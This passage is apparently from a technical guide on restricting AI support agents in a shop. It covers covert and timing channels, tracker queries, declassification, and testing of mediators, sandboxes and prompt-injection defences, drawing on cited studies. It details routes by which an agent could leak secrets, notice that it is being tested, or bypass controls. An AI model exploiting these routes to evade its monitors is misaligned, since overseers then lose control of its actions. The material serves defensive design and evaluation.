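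The $30 also has to stay the same no matter how many tickets are open. If the shop divided the pool by the number of open tickets, each agent could estimate that number from its share. The employee who handles the two $40 claims can see the whole pool, so their answer to B may still depend on what A spent.

### Refusals and names

Suppose B asks to read O5121, which belongs to a stranger. If the reply is "you may not read this order" for real orders and "no such order" for unused numbers, B can find out which orders exist. The shop should send the same reply in both cases. Goguen and Meseguer give the example of a file that doesn't exist at first. If the commands that create or change the file must not interfere with a user, the system must keep reporting to that user that the file doesn't exist, even after someone else creates it. Tools that accept only handles avoid the problem, because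 B cannot name O5121.

An agent can also combine refusals. Suppose the shop adds a tool that reports whether the pool could cover a given amount. Six yes-or-no answers can distinguish 64 cases, so six questions are enough to find a whole-dollar balance between $0 and $60. The shop could prevent this by having the tool accept only an order on the agent's own ticket and test that order's full price.

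Refusals best stop a model from trying again when they include the current value of the condition that failed. For B, that value is the pool's balance. The shop can instead say only that the pool can't cover the refund. B already knows that O5120 has arrived and costs $40, so this message reveals little more than the refusal itself.

Names and numbers can reveal facts about records that an agent can't open. If the shop numbers refunds in order, and B's two refunds are R214 and R219, B knows that others issued four in between. The version number of the trusted state also reveals activity elsewhere, because it rises with every change in the shop. The shop can give refunds random references and leave the version number out of the view, since the mediator needs it but the agent doesn't. File names need the same care, because an agent that sees "fraud-review-C7.pdf" in a folder learns about the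 fraud review of C7 even if it can't open the file.

### Queues and delays

Agents can also signal through any other resource they share. Oracle's *Trusted Solaris Developer's Guide* describes a server with a queue of limited size. If clients can add and remove requests, one client can signal by filling the queue or leaving space in it, and another can read the signal by checking whether the queue is full. In the shop, agents might share a queue that holds up to 20 cases for supervisors. Giving each agent its own quota of places closes the channel, but some places will stay empty while other agents wait.

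According to *Estimating Covert Channel Bandwidth in Operating Systems*, Richard Kemmerer's minimum conditions for a storage channel include a variable that both sender and receiver can access and a way for the sender to change it. A designer can therefore look for such channels by listing every resource that two agents share and noting who can change it and who can notice the change. The shop's list would include the refund pool and the supervisors' queue.

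Shmatikov's *0x1A Great Papers in Computer Security* describes a timing channel as one that carries information in when something happens, not in what happens. Suppose the mediator answers "no such order" after 2 milliseconds for an unused number, but takes 5 milliseconds to give the same answer for a stranger's order because it also looks up the owner. A model that reads only the text would miss the difference, but a program it runs in the Python tool could measure it. The shop could hide the difference by holding every reply until 10 milliseconds have passed, but this would slow every reply.

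Lecture slides from Purdue University on Steven Lipner's 1975 paper *A Comment on the Confinement Problem* describe a more thorough remedy, in which each user sees a virtual clock that depends only on that user's own activity. Nobody else's work can then make a reply seem late. It is unclear whether this is possible, because people can also judge time from outside the system. An agent that can read the time on a web page can do the same.

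### Totals that add up to a secret

Goguen and Meseguer set aside the problem of users who infer forbidden facts from permitted ones. The problem is clearest in databases that publish only statistics, where every answer is meant to be harmless. Denning, Denning and Schwartz (1979), in *The Tracker*, studied databases that refuse any query about too few people. Such databases must also refuse queries about nearly everyone, because someone could subtract the answer from the overall total to learn about the few people left out.

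Their example is a fictional college with 12 employees, whose database answers only queries that cover between 2 and 10 of them. The questioner knows that Dodd is a woman and a professor of computer science, and wants to know her salary. The database refuses to total the salaries of female computer science professors, because she is the only one. But it answers two broader queries:

| Group | People | Total salaries |
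|---|---|---|
| all women | 5 | $90,000 |
| women who are not computer science professors | 4 | $75,000 |
| difference | 1 | $15,000 |

Dodd earns $15,000. The second group is called a tracker, and this one works only for Dodd. Denning and colleagues also found general trackers, which work for anyone in the database. Let q(G) be the total for a group G, C the group that the questioner wants to know about, and T the tracker. If C is too small for a direct query, then

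q(C) = q(C or T) + q(C or not T) − q(everyone)

The first two terms together count everyone once and the members of C a second time, so subtracting the total for everyone leaves the total for C. If T is the men, the calculation is $119,000 + $90,000 − $194,000 = $15,000, which is again Dodd's salary. The questioner gets the total for everyone by adding the totals for men and women, both of which the database will give.

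If the smallest permitted group has k people and the database has n, any group with between 2k and n − 2k members is a general tracker. One always exists if n is at least 4k and the people fall into at least 2k + 1 distinguishable groups. Raising k far enough to rule out trackers would make the database nearly useless for statistics, and might still not protect everyone in it. Denning and colleagues concluded that a database can't both give exact statistics about arbitrary groups and keep individual records completely secret.

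The same subtraction would work in the shop. Suppose a reporting tool gives refund totals for any group of at least five orders. Today's 14 refunds come to $610, and the 13 that went to customers outside Leeds come to $545. The one customer in Leeds therefore received $65.

Denning and colleagues didn't expect limits on the wording of queries to help much. They saw more promise in dividing the records into fixed blocks and answering only about whole blocks, or in adding random changes to the data or the answers. In *Secure Statistical Databases with Random Sample Queries*, Denning later proposed computing each answer from a random sample of the group. The questioner then can't control exactly which records an answer covers, so subtraction no longer isolates one person. As the group grows, the error shrinks and the effort needed to expose someone increases. A support agent doesn't need shop-wide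 totals, so the simplest remedy is not to offer the tool that returns them.

### Fragments from separate sessions

A limit on each answer doesn't cap the total someone can collect over time. *Declassification* (Sabelfeld and Sands, 2009) describes a policy that releases at most four digits of a credit card number with each purchase. The policy doesn't fix which digits, so an attacker can ask for different ones each time and get all 16 digits in four purchases.

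In the shop, C7 could open four tickets and ask four agents for different digits of the card that will receive the refund. Always releasing the same four digits helps, because later answers then add nothing to the first. Starting each agent with an empty context doesn't help, because C7 keeps the fragments. For secrets with no natural fixed part to release, the trusted state can record how much the shop has released about each one across all agents. The shop could also use this record to detect tracker queries spread over several sessions.

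### What the model already knows

If an agent's outputs are the same for every possible value of a secret, they give it no reason to change its beliefs:

P(secret | everything the agent sees) = P(secret)

Noninterference guarantees only this, and the belief on the right may already be accurate. The shop can hide O2's price, but if O2 is a well-known pair of headphones, the model may have learned in training that they cost about $120. It may also have learned a famous customer's home town, or how a popular brand of shop software numbers its orders. Goguen and Meseguer acknowledged that users learn things outside the system and did not try to model this. Removing a fact from the view is therefore weak protection if the fact, or a good clue to it, was public when the model was trained.

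An agent can also infer from its surroundings what the view leaves out. A shop with exactly 10,000 orders, prices in round dollars and customers called C1 to C50 looks like a test, and a model that has read about such tests may conclude that it is in one. That conclusion may be wrong, as Claude Mythos 5's was in Anthropic's cybersecurity evaluations.

Here the secret is whether the agent is in a test or at work, and noninterference would require both situations to produce identical outputs. Designers can get closer to this by using the same software for both and giving test records the same irregularities as real ones. But they can't list every clue a model might notice, so the shop's safeguards should work whether or not the agent believes it is in a test, as the mediator's check does.

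### Releasing facts on purpose

Some systems would be useless if they revealed nothing about their secrets. A password checker reveals something even when it rejects a login, because the person then knows that the attempted password was wrong. The usual name for deliberate release is declassification. Sabelfeld and Sands classify policies for it by what the system releases, who controls the release, where in the system it happens, and when. For the pool, the shop's policy might be:

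| Question | The shop's answer |
|---|---|
| What? | whether the pool can cover the full price of an order on the agent's ticket |
| Who? | the shop's rule decides, and nothing that a customer writes can change it |
| Where? | only in the program that computes action sets and the mediator's replies |
| When? | while the ticket is open and the order is otherwise refundable |

Delimited release, defined by Sabelfeld and Andrew Myers, is one way to specify precisely what a system may reveal. The designer lists expressions whose values the system may reveal. If two states have the same values for those expressions and for everything the agent may already see, the agent's outputs must be the same in both.

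For B, the expression is "the pool holds at least $40." Pools of $60 and $50 both make it true, so B must see the same menu in both cases. The menus may differ between $60 and $20. The shop's contract passes this test. The contract that caps refunds at the pool's balance fails, because balances of $30 and $20 both make the expression false but give B different limits.

A weakness of delimited release is that if the designer lists an encrypted card number as releasable, the definition also allows the system to release the card number itself. The definition depends only on which states the agent can tell apart, not on how hard the encryption is to break. Different card numbers have different encrypted forms, so the definition treats a card number and its encrypted form as the same information.

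The original form of noninterference can't express the rule that information may flow only through an approved go-between. Rushby's example is a downgrader, a trusted component that decides which secret material may pass to people with lower clearance. The material must not reach them by any other route. Rushby adopts a version for such cases in which one party's action may affect another only if the go-between acts afterwards.

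In the shop, the go-between could be the employee who handles $40 claims under the fixed reservations. A's spending could then affect B only through that employee's decisions. Rushby treats what the go-between should release as a separate problem, so the shop would still have to write rules for its employee.

### Choosing which secrets to protect strictly

To achieve strict noninterference, a shared system has to give up most of the benefit of sharing. The shop would have to divide its money, its supervisors' time and its computers' capacity in advance, and leave unused shares idle. It would also have to find every channel, and Lampson doubted that anyone could do this rigorously in even a moderately complex system. According to the Purdue slides, Lipner concluded that designers can close storage and legitimate channels with little loss of efficiency, but that closing covert channels seems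 to reduce performance unreasonably.

Lampson suggested limiting a covert channel's capacity as a cheaper alternative for customers who can accept some leakage. The National Computer Security Center's *A Guide to Understanding Covert Channel Analysis of Trusted Systems* (1993), written for makers and evaluators of secure American military computers, turns this into a procedure. Designers identify the channels, estimate the highest rate at which each could carry data, and then eliminate, slow or monitor each one. CSF Tools' *SC-31* reproduces a similar control from the US government's current catalogue of security controls, which requires an analysis of covert channels and an estimate of their maximum bandwidth. The catalogue doesn't include this control in its standard set for any type of system, even those where a breach would do the most damage.

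Capacity limits protect large secrets better than small ones. American military evaluators in the 1980s considered channels slower than one bit per second acceptable for most uses. At one bit per second, copying a large database would take years. But a 16-digit card number, which contains at most log₂(10¹⁶), or about 53 bits, would leak in under a minute, and the single bit that records whether the shop suspects C7 of fraud would leak in a second.

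The shop should also deal with its widest channels first. The guide argues that covert channels aren't worth analysing where users decide who may receive their data, because a hostile program acting for a user can send the data through ordinary requests. Likewise, a support agent that knows a card number could write it to C7, and reducing the refund limit from 5.4 bits to one would not prevent that.

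Goguen and Meseguer define a security policy as a set of noninterference statements, so a designer can write strict statements for some secrets and weaker ones for the rest. The cost depends mostly on whether the agents' work has to depend on the secret:

- Card numbers: the rules that compute views and actions never read the full number, so strict protection is cheap. The main exception is a refund that the card company declines. The agent has to learn that the payment failed, which reveals something about the card, so the shop should list this as a deliberate release, along with the four fixed digits.
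- Suspicion of fraud: if only suspected customers need a supervisor's approval, an agent can recognise them by that requirement. The shop can protect the secret by sending every refund above a fixed amount to a supervisor, who can see the suspicion. This creates extra work for supervisors.
- The pool's balance: refunds have to depend on it, and a competitor or thief would gain little from knowing it. The shop can reveal whether the pool covers an order and accept that an agent with many orders will learn more.

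If a secret needs strict protection, so does everything the shop computes from it. Suppose the shop hides its suspicions of fraud but shows agents a "customer priority" score, which the software lowers for suspected customers. An agent that compares two customers with similar histories could identify the suspected one from the lower score. To find such leaks, the designer has to trace each secret through every rule that reads it and every rule that uses the results.

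## Testing whether the restriction holds and what it costs

A designer who traces secrets through the rules on paper finds only the leaks they think to look for, so the shop also has to test the running software. It can do this in five steps, on a copy of the system that has invented customers and no connection to the real card company.

### Step 1: change the hidden facts

The tester makes two copies of the trusted state that differ only in facts the agent must not learn, derives the agent's environment from each, and compares the results. For the agent on C7's ticket, the second copy could change the prices of the other 9,997 orders, C7's card number and the shop's suspicions of fraud. The view and the action set should be identical. The pool's balance is a partial exception. The shop has decided to reveal whether the pool can cover O1, so the menu should change only when the balance crosses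 $40.

A program can generate thousands of such pairs. In *Testing Noninterference, Quickly*, Hriţcu, Lampropoulos and colleagues (2014) used QuickCheck, a tool that generates random test cases, on designs for simple computers that label data as secret or public. Each test ran two programs that differed only in their secret numbers, then compared the computer's memory after each run. In the first leak they describe, a program wrote a public number to a memory location whose address was secret, so the number's position gave away secret information. Their best methods quickly found simple examples of more than 45 bugs.

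Random pairs can miss a leak that appears only in unusual states. For a $40 order, the faulty contract that caps each refund at the pool's balance reveals the exact balance only when the pool holds less than $40. If the tester picks both balances at random between $0 and $10,000, only about one pair in 64,000 will expose the fault. Picking balances close to order prices exposes it almost at once. Hriţcu and colleagues also found that checking conditions on single steps, like Rushby's, can work much better than comparing only the final results.

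The tester has to let the agent act, too. *Strong and Provably Secure Database Access Control* (2015) gives an example in which a user can read and add to one table, and can also read a view of the values it shares with a hidden table. The readable table starts empty, so the view is empty whatever the hidden table contains. When the user adds 27 to the readable table, 27 appears in the view only if the hidden table contains it. A comparison at the start would miss this leak, so the tester should send the same actions to both copies and compare what the agent can see after each one. The comparison should include response times, because *Plaintext Recovery Against Post-Filtering Access Control* (2026) describes how a database's speed can depend on rows the user can't see.

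Someone should also plant a leak on purpose. If the test doesn't find it, a clean result means little.

### Step 2: list every path to an effect

The mediator protects only paths that go through it. *Metis* (2026), a design for controlling software agents' tools, points out that tools with equivalent effects may go through different checks, so designers need to report which paths a control covers.

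Toyoda, Leung and U (2026), in *guardscope*, list 15 paths by which an agent's decision can take effect. They also describe eight ways to place a control, and work out which paths each one checks:

| Where the control sits | Paths it always checks, of 15 |
|---|---|
| No control | 0 |
| A gateway for tool calls over the web | 1 |
| The same, with direct internet connections blocked | 1, and it prevents another |
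| The same, with local tools also routed through the gateway | 3, and it prevents another |
| The agent's own software (three versions) | 5 |
| The operating system's kernel | 13 |

Five paths bypass every control outside the kernel, including files that the agent's software opens directly, scheduled jobs, and programs that keep running after a tool call ends. But a kernel control like ActPlane can't distinguish one refund from another.

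The researchers' program, guardscope, tests such claims on real systems. It replays 15 fixed actions without a language model, while a sensor in the kernel records what happens. It compares this record with the control's log and classifies each action as checked, bypassed or prevented. Before each run, guardscope sends an action that the control must refuse, and it starts the run only after the refusal appears in the log. Otherwise, a control that hadn't finished starting would look like one with gaps.

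Toyoda and colleagues ran guardscope on two agent programs, Pi and OpenClaw. The controls included Microsoft's agent governance toolkit, a gateway called agentgateway, Pi's own permission system and ActPlane, the kernel-level system described earlier. Seven of the 15 actions were tool calls, and the other eight involved files, processes, credentials and direct connections. Pi's permission system combined with a gateway checked all seven tool calls, but the other eight actions took effect unchecked. ActPlane checked seven of those eight but none of the tool calls. Adding ActPlane to Pi's permission system and the gateway would have covered 14 actions, but the researchers didn't run all three together. ActPlane loaded on only one of the three kernel versions they tried.

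The 15 actions used only four of the 15 paths, so the table is based mostly on analysis. "Checked" means only that an action reached the control, which may still have made the wrong decision.

For the shop, the tester should list every way that money can leave, a record can change or a stranger's data can reach the agent. The tester then tries one harmless action on each path and looks for a matching entry in the mediator's log. If the action takes effect without an entry, the path bypasses the mediator.

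A call can also change after the mediator approves it. *Do Tool Calls Execute as Intended?* (2026) examines the chain of programs between an agent and its tools. Each program rewrites the call for the next one, which may interpret it differently without reporting an error. If the payment software treated the decimal point in "40.00" as a thousands separator, it would pay C7 $4,000. The tester should therefore compare the call the mediator approved with the one that a test version of the card company's service received.

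### Step 3: send hostile actions straight to the mediator

Sending harmful requests to the agent is a poor way to test the mediator, because the model may refuse them before the mediator has anything to check. *PARALLAX* (Fokou, 2026) reports this problem with OpenParallax, a personal agent whose language model runs in a separate process and can't act directly. Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Llama 3.1 8B refused every harmful request, whether the protection was on or off. Fokou therefore left out the model and sent hostile tool calls directly to the mediator, as if an attacker had taken complete control of the model.

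OpenParallax checks calls in up to four stages. It applies fixed rules, then a list of dangerous patterns together with a small trained classifier, then a separate language model that sees only the proposed action. The last stage is a person. Fokou tested two settings with 280 hostile calls in nine categories, such as planted instructions, disguised commands and attacks on the checker itself, and with 50 legitimate calls:

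| Setting | Hostile calls blocked | Legitimate calls blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Default | 277 of 280 (98.9%) | 0 of 50 |
| Maximum security | 280 of 280 (100%) | 18 of 50 (36%) |

The classifier caused most of the difference. It was trained to recognise malicious text and often misclassified ordinary emails and file contents, which accounts for 14 of the 18 wrongly blocked calls. The default setting sends seven types of action to the language model instead. The three hostile calls that got through were ambiguous, such as deleting a temporary file, and the language model lacked the context to identify the harm.

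Fokou built both the system and the test, and added rules and 17 patterns before the final count to close gaps found in early runs. The results show that the system can block attacks its designer knew about, but they are weaker evidence about new ones. Fokou's claim that the system stays safe with only its first two stages is untested, because the language model was on in both settings. Of the 280 blocked calls, the first two stages stopped 206, the language model stopped 73, and a person stopped one.

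The shop can test its mediator more thoroughly because the mediator applies fixed rules to a small set of actions. At version 17, the tester can propose a full refund of each of the 10,000 orders and confirm that the mediator accepts only the refund of O1. For O1, it should accept every amount from one cent to $40 and refuse zero, negative amounts and $40.01. The tester should also try repeating a completed refund, using another agent's handle, and presenting an approval for a different order. The expected answers should come from the shop's written policy, because answers taken from the mediator's code would repeat its mistakes.

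### Step 4: try what the description says is impossible

A mediator that passes every test is little use if the agent can bypass it, so the next tests run inside the sandbox. During OpenParallax's startup, the agent's process tries to write a file outside its sandbox, read a known file on the host machine, open a forbidden network connection and reach the process that checks its calls. If any attempt succeeds, the system does not start.

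The shop's start-up test already confirms that the order database and the refund service can't be reached from inside the sandbox. To keep such probes harmless, the tester can use a dummy file that contains a random word and a web server that the shop owns. Each probe should first succeed from outside the sandbox, because a probe with a misspelled address fails everywhere and could be mistaken for a working block.

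The tester should also run the probes indirectly. OpenParallax checks the command that starts a script but not the script's contents, so its tester would need to run the same probes from a script the agent wrote. In the shop, the tester should ask each permitted service to fetch the random word from the web server. This would reveal an indirect connection like the one through OpenAI's package service.

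### Step 5: run ordinary work

A mediator that refuses everything would pass the first four steps, so the tester also runs ordinary tickets with and without the restrictions and counts wrong refusals, failed tasks, added delay and requests for human help. For example, the fixed $30 reservations would hide the pool completely in step 1 but send every $40 refund to an employee.

Narisetty, Kore and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents*, propose similar measures and apply some of them to Progent, a system that checks each tool call against rules. A language model writes Progent's rules and can update them during a task. The researchers used a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B, and tasks from AgentDojo that contained planted instructions. Their results were as follows, without Progent and then with it:

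| Area | Attacks that succeeded | Tasks completed under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Banking | 19.0%, then 1.9% | 31.9%, then 31.9% |
| Slack (workplace chat) | 58.3%, then 10.8% | 47.5%, then 20.8% |
| Office work | 0%, then 0% | 56.3%, then 28.5% |
| Average | 25.8%, then 4.2% | 45.2%, then 27.1% |

Results varied widely around the averages. In banking, Progent stopped most attacks without reducing the number of completed tasks. In office work, it halved the number of completed tasks with no measurable benefit, because no attack had succeeded without it. The protected runs also made about 15 times as many model calls as the unprotected ones. A stronger model might lose fewer completed tasks. The study has not been peer-reviewed.

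The losses can be much smaller. In published figures cited by Narisetty and colleagues, CaMeL completed 77% of AgentDojo's tasks under attack, compared with 84% for an undefended agent, and used nearly three times as many tokens. RTBAS, which tracks where data comes from before allowing a tool call, reported a loss of about 2%. But CaMeL's failure on AgentDyn showed that the shop can't rely on figures from someone else's tasks.

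Even small rates of wrong refusal add up over a ticket. OpenParallax's maximum setting blocked 36% of legitimate calls. At that rate, if each refusal were independent, about nine in ten tickets that need five actions would have at least one legitimate call refused. Delays also add up: OpenParallax's fixed rules took less than a millisecond, but the median check took 1.9 seconds at the classifier stage and 2.1 seconds at the language model stage. Fokou attributes most of the classifier's delay to inefficient software and expects to reduce it greatly.

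### How much a clean result proves

Three failures in 280 is a rate of about 1.1%, but a different sample of similar attacks might have produced more. With 95% confidence, the true rate is below about 2.7%. Even a test with no failures leaves some doubt. Carter and Woolson (2004), in *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies*, work this out for medical trials in which no patient suffers a given side effect. If the true failure rate is π, the chance of no failures in n independent cases is (1 − π)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the rate at which this chance falls to 5%:

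(1 − π)ⁿ = 0.05, so π = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For n = 280, the bound is about 1.1%. The simpler formula 3/n gives almost the same answer. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends this formula for samples above 30, but warns that seeing no harm doesn't prove a treatment harmless.

| Cases without a failure | 95% upper bound on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| 26 | 10.9% |
| 50 | 5.8% |
| 280 | 1.1% |
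| 2,995 | 0.1% |

The formula assumes that the cases are independent and drawn from the same mix of attacks that the system will face. Ten versions of one disguised command may all succeed or fail together, so they count as fewer than ten independent cases. Only 26 of Fokou's cases attacked the checker itself, so the perfect score is consistent with a success rate of up to 10.9% for an attacker who uses only that kind of attack. Because Fokou changed the rules after seeing failures, a proper bound would need new cases. The default setting wrongly refused none of the 50 legitimate calls, but that result is also consistent with a wrong-refusal rate of 5.8%. At that rate, about a quarter of five-action tickets would include a wrong refusal.

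Real attackers can also try again. If each independent attempt had a 1.1% chance of success, an attacker making 100 attempts would have about a two-in-three chance of succeeding at least once. Narisetty and colleagues cite Anthropic's tests of Claude Opus 4.5 without such a mediator, in which attacks using instructions planted during coding work succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt and 63.0% with 100.

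An attacker who studies the defence can succeed more often. Narisetty and colleagues note that adaptive attacks defeated most of 12 earlier defences over 90% of the time, although the original tests of most of these defences had found attack success rates near zero. The researchers tried one adaptive attack on Progent, aimed at the language model that updates its rules. It succeeded 2.6% of the time, compared with 4.2% for the ordinary attack. They suspect that the disguised wording also made the agent less likely to follow the instruction, so the lower rate may be due as much to a weak attack as to the defence.

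Some attackers may wait until testing is over. Singh (2026), in *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries*, considers one who leaves an agent alone until it passes a test and then interferes. If approval is permanent and nobody inspects the next H tasks, such an attacker can cause at least this many extra violations on average:

H(v − p)(1 − γ)

Here v is the violation rate with interference, p is the rate without it, and 1 − γ is the minimum chance that the test approves an unattacked agent. With 1,000 tickets, v = 10%, p = 1% and 1 − γ = 95%, the result is about 86 violations. A stricter test doesn't help if it approves unattacked agents just as often. In one of Singh's experiments, a monitor that could withdraw approval reduced violations from 12.00 to 3.81 per 24 tasks, though the agent also carried out fewer tasks.

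The shop's mediator applies the same rules before and after the test, so an attacker gains no advantage by waiting. But the mediator can't determine whether O1 arrived broken. The shop still has to monitor the agent's choices within its action set.

### What a proof adds

Unlike any finite test of a large system, a proof can cover every case, including attacks nobody has thought of. Sterling's invariant theorem holds whatever the agents propose, and PerMIT's theorems hold whatever the untrusted text contains.

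Even with a proof, the software may not match the formal model, and the model's policy may be wrong. The proof also assumes that the operating system and hardware work correctly and that no path bypasses the mediator. A proof about outputs may ignore how long they take to produce.

Even mature software can break such assumptions. *Detecting DBMS Bugs by Constructing Equivalent Representations of Intermediate Query Results* (2026) tested four database systems, including MySQL and MariaDB, by expressing the same part of a query in different ways, including as a view, and checking whether the answers matched. It found 64 bugs, 63 of which the developers confirmed. If a database filters rows wrongly, an agent may see another customer's order even though the shop's rule has been proved correct.

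Hriţcu and colleagues recommend testing a design before trying to prove it correct, since people can waste a lot of time trying to prove something false. Their tests also helped them find the invariants they needed for a computer-checked proof of their most complex design. The shop could likewise test first and then write proofs for the mediator and for the rule that computes environments, both of which are small. It would still have to test the database, the network and the sandbox.

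### The evidence a reviewer should ask for

A reviewer should start with the list of paths, because one unguarded path can make every other result irrelevant. Before accepting the system, the reviewer should have:

- **Paths:** every known route to an effect, the control that checks it, and an independent record of a test on that route. The list should mark routes that nobody has tested.
- **Hidden facts:** what each agent must not learn, what the shop releases on purpose, and the results of the paired-state tests, including whether they caught a planted leak.
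- **Hostile calls:** cases written by someone who didn't build the system, and kept from its designers until they had fixed the rules. The results should give the number of cases and the upper bound for each category.
- **Adaptive attacks:** what the attackers knew about the defence, how many attempts they had, and how often they succeeded.
- **Sandbox probes:** logs from the configuration that will go into use, with proof that each probe works outside the sandbox.
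- **Ordinary work:** wrong refusals, failed tasks, delays and requests for a person, measured on the shop's own tickets with the model it will use and the same settings as the hostile tests.
- **Proofs:** the exact statement proved, its assumptions, and the evidence for each assumption.
- **Later changes:** who monitors the system, who can withdraw its approval, and which changes to the model, rules, tools or network require new tests.
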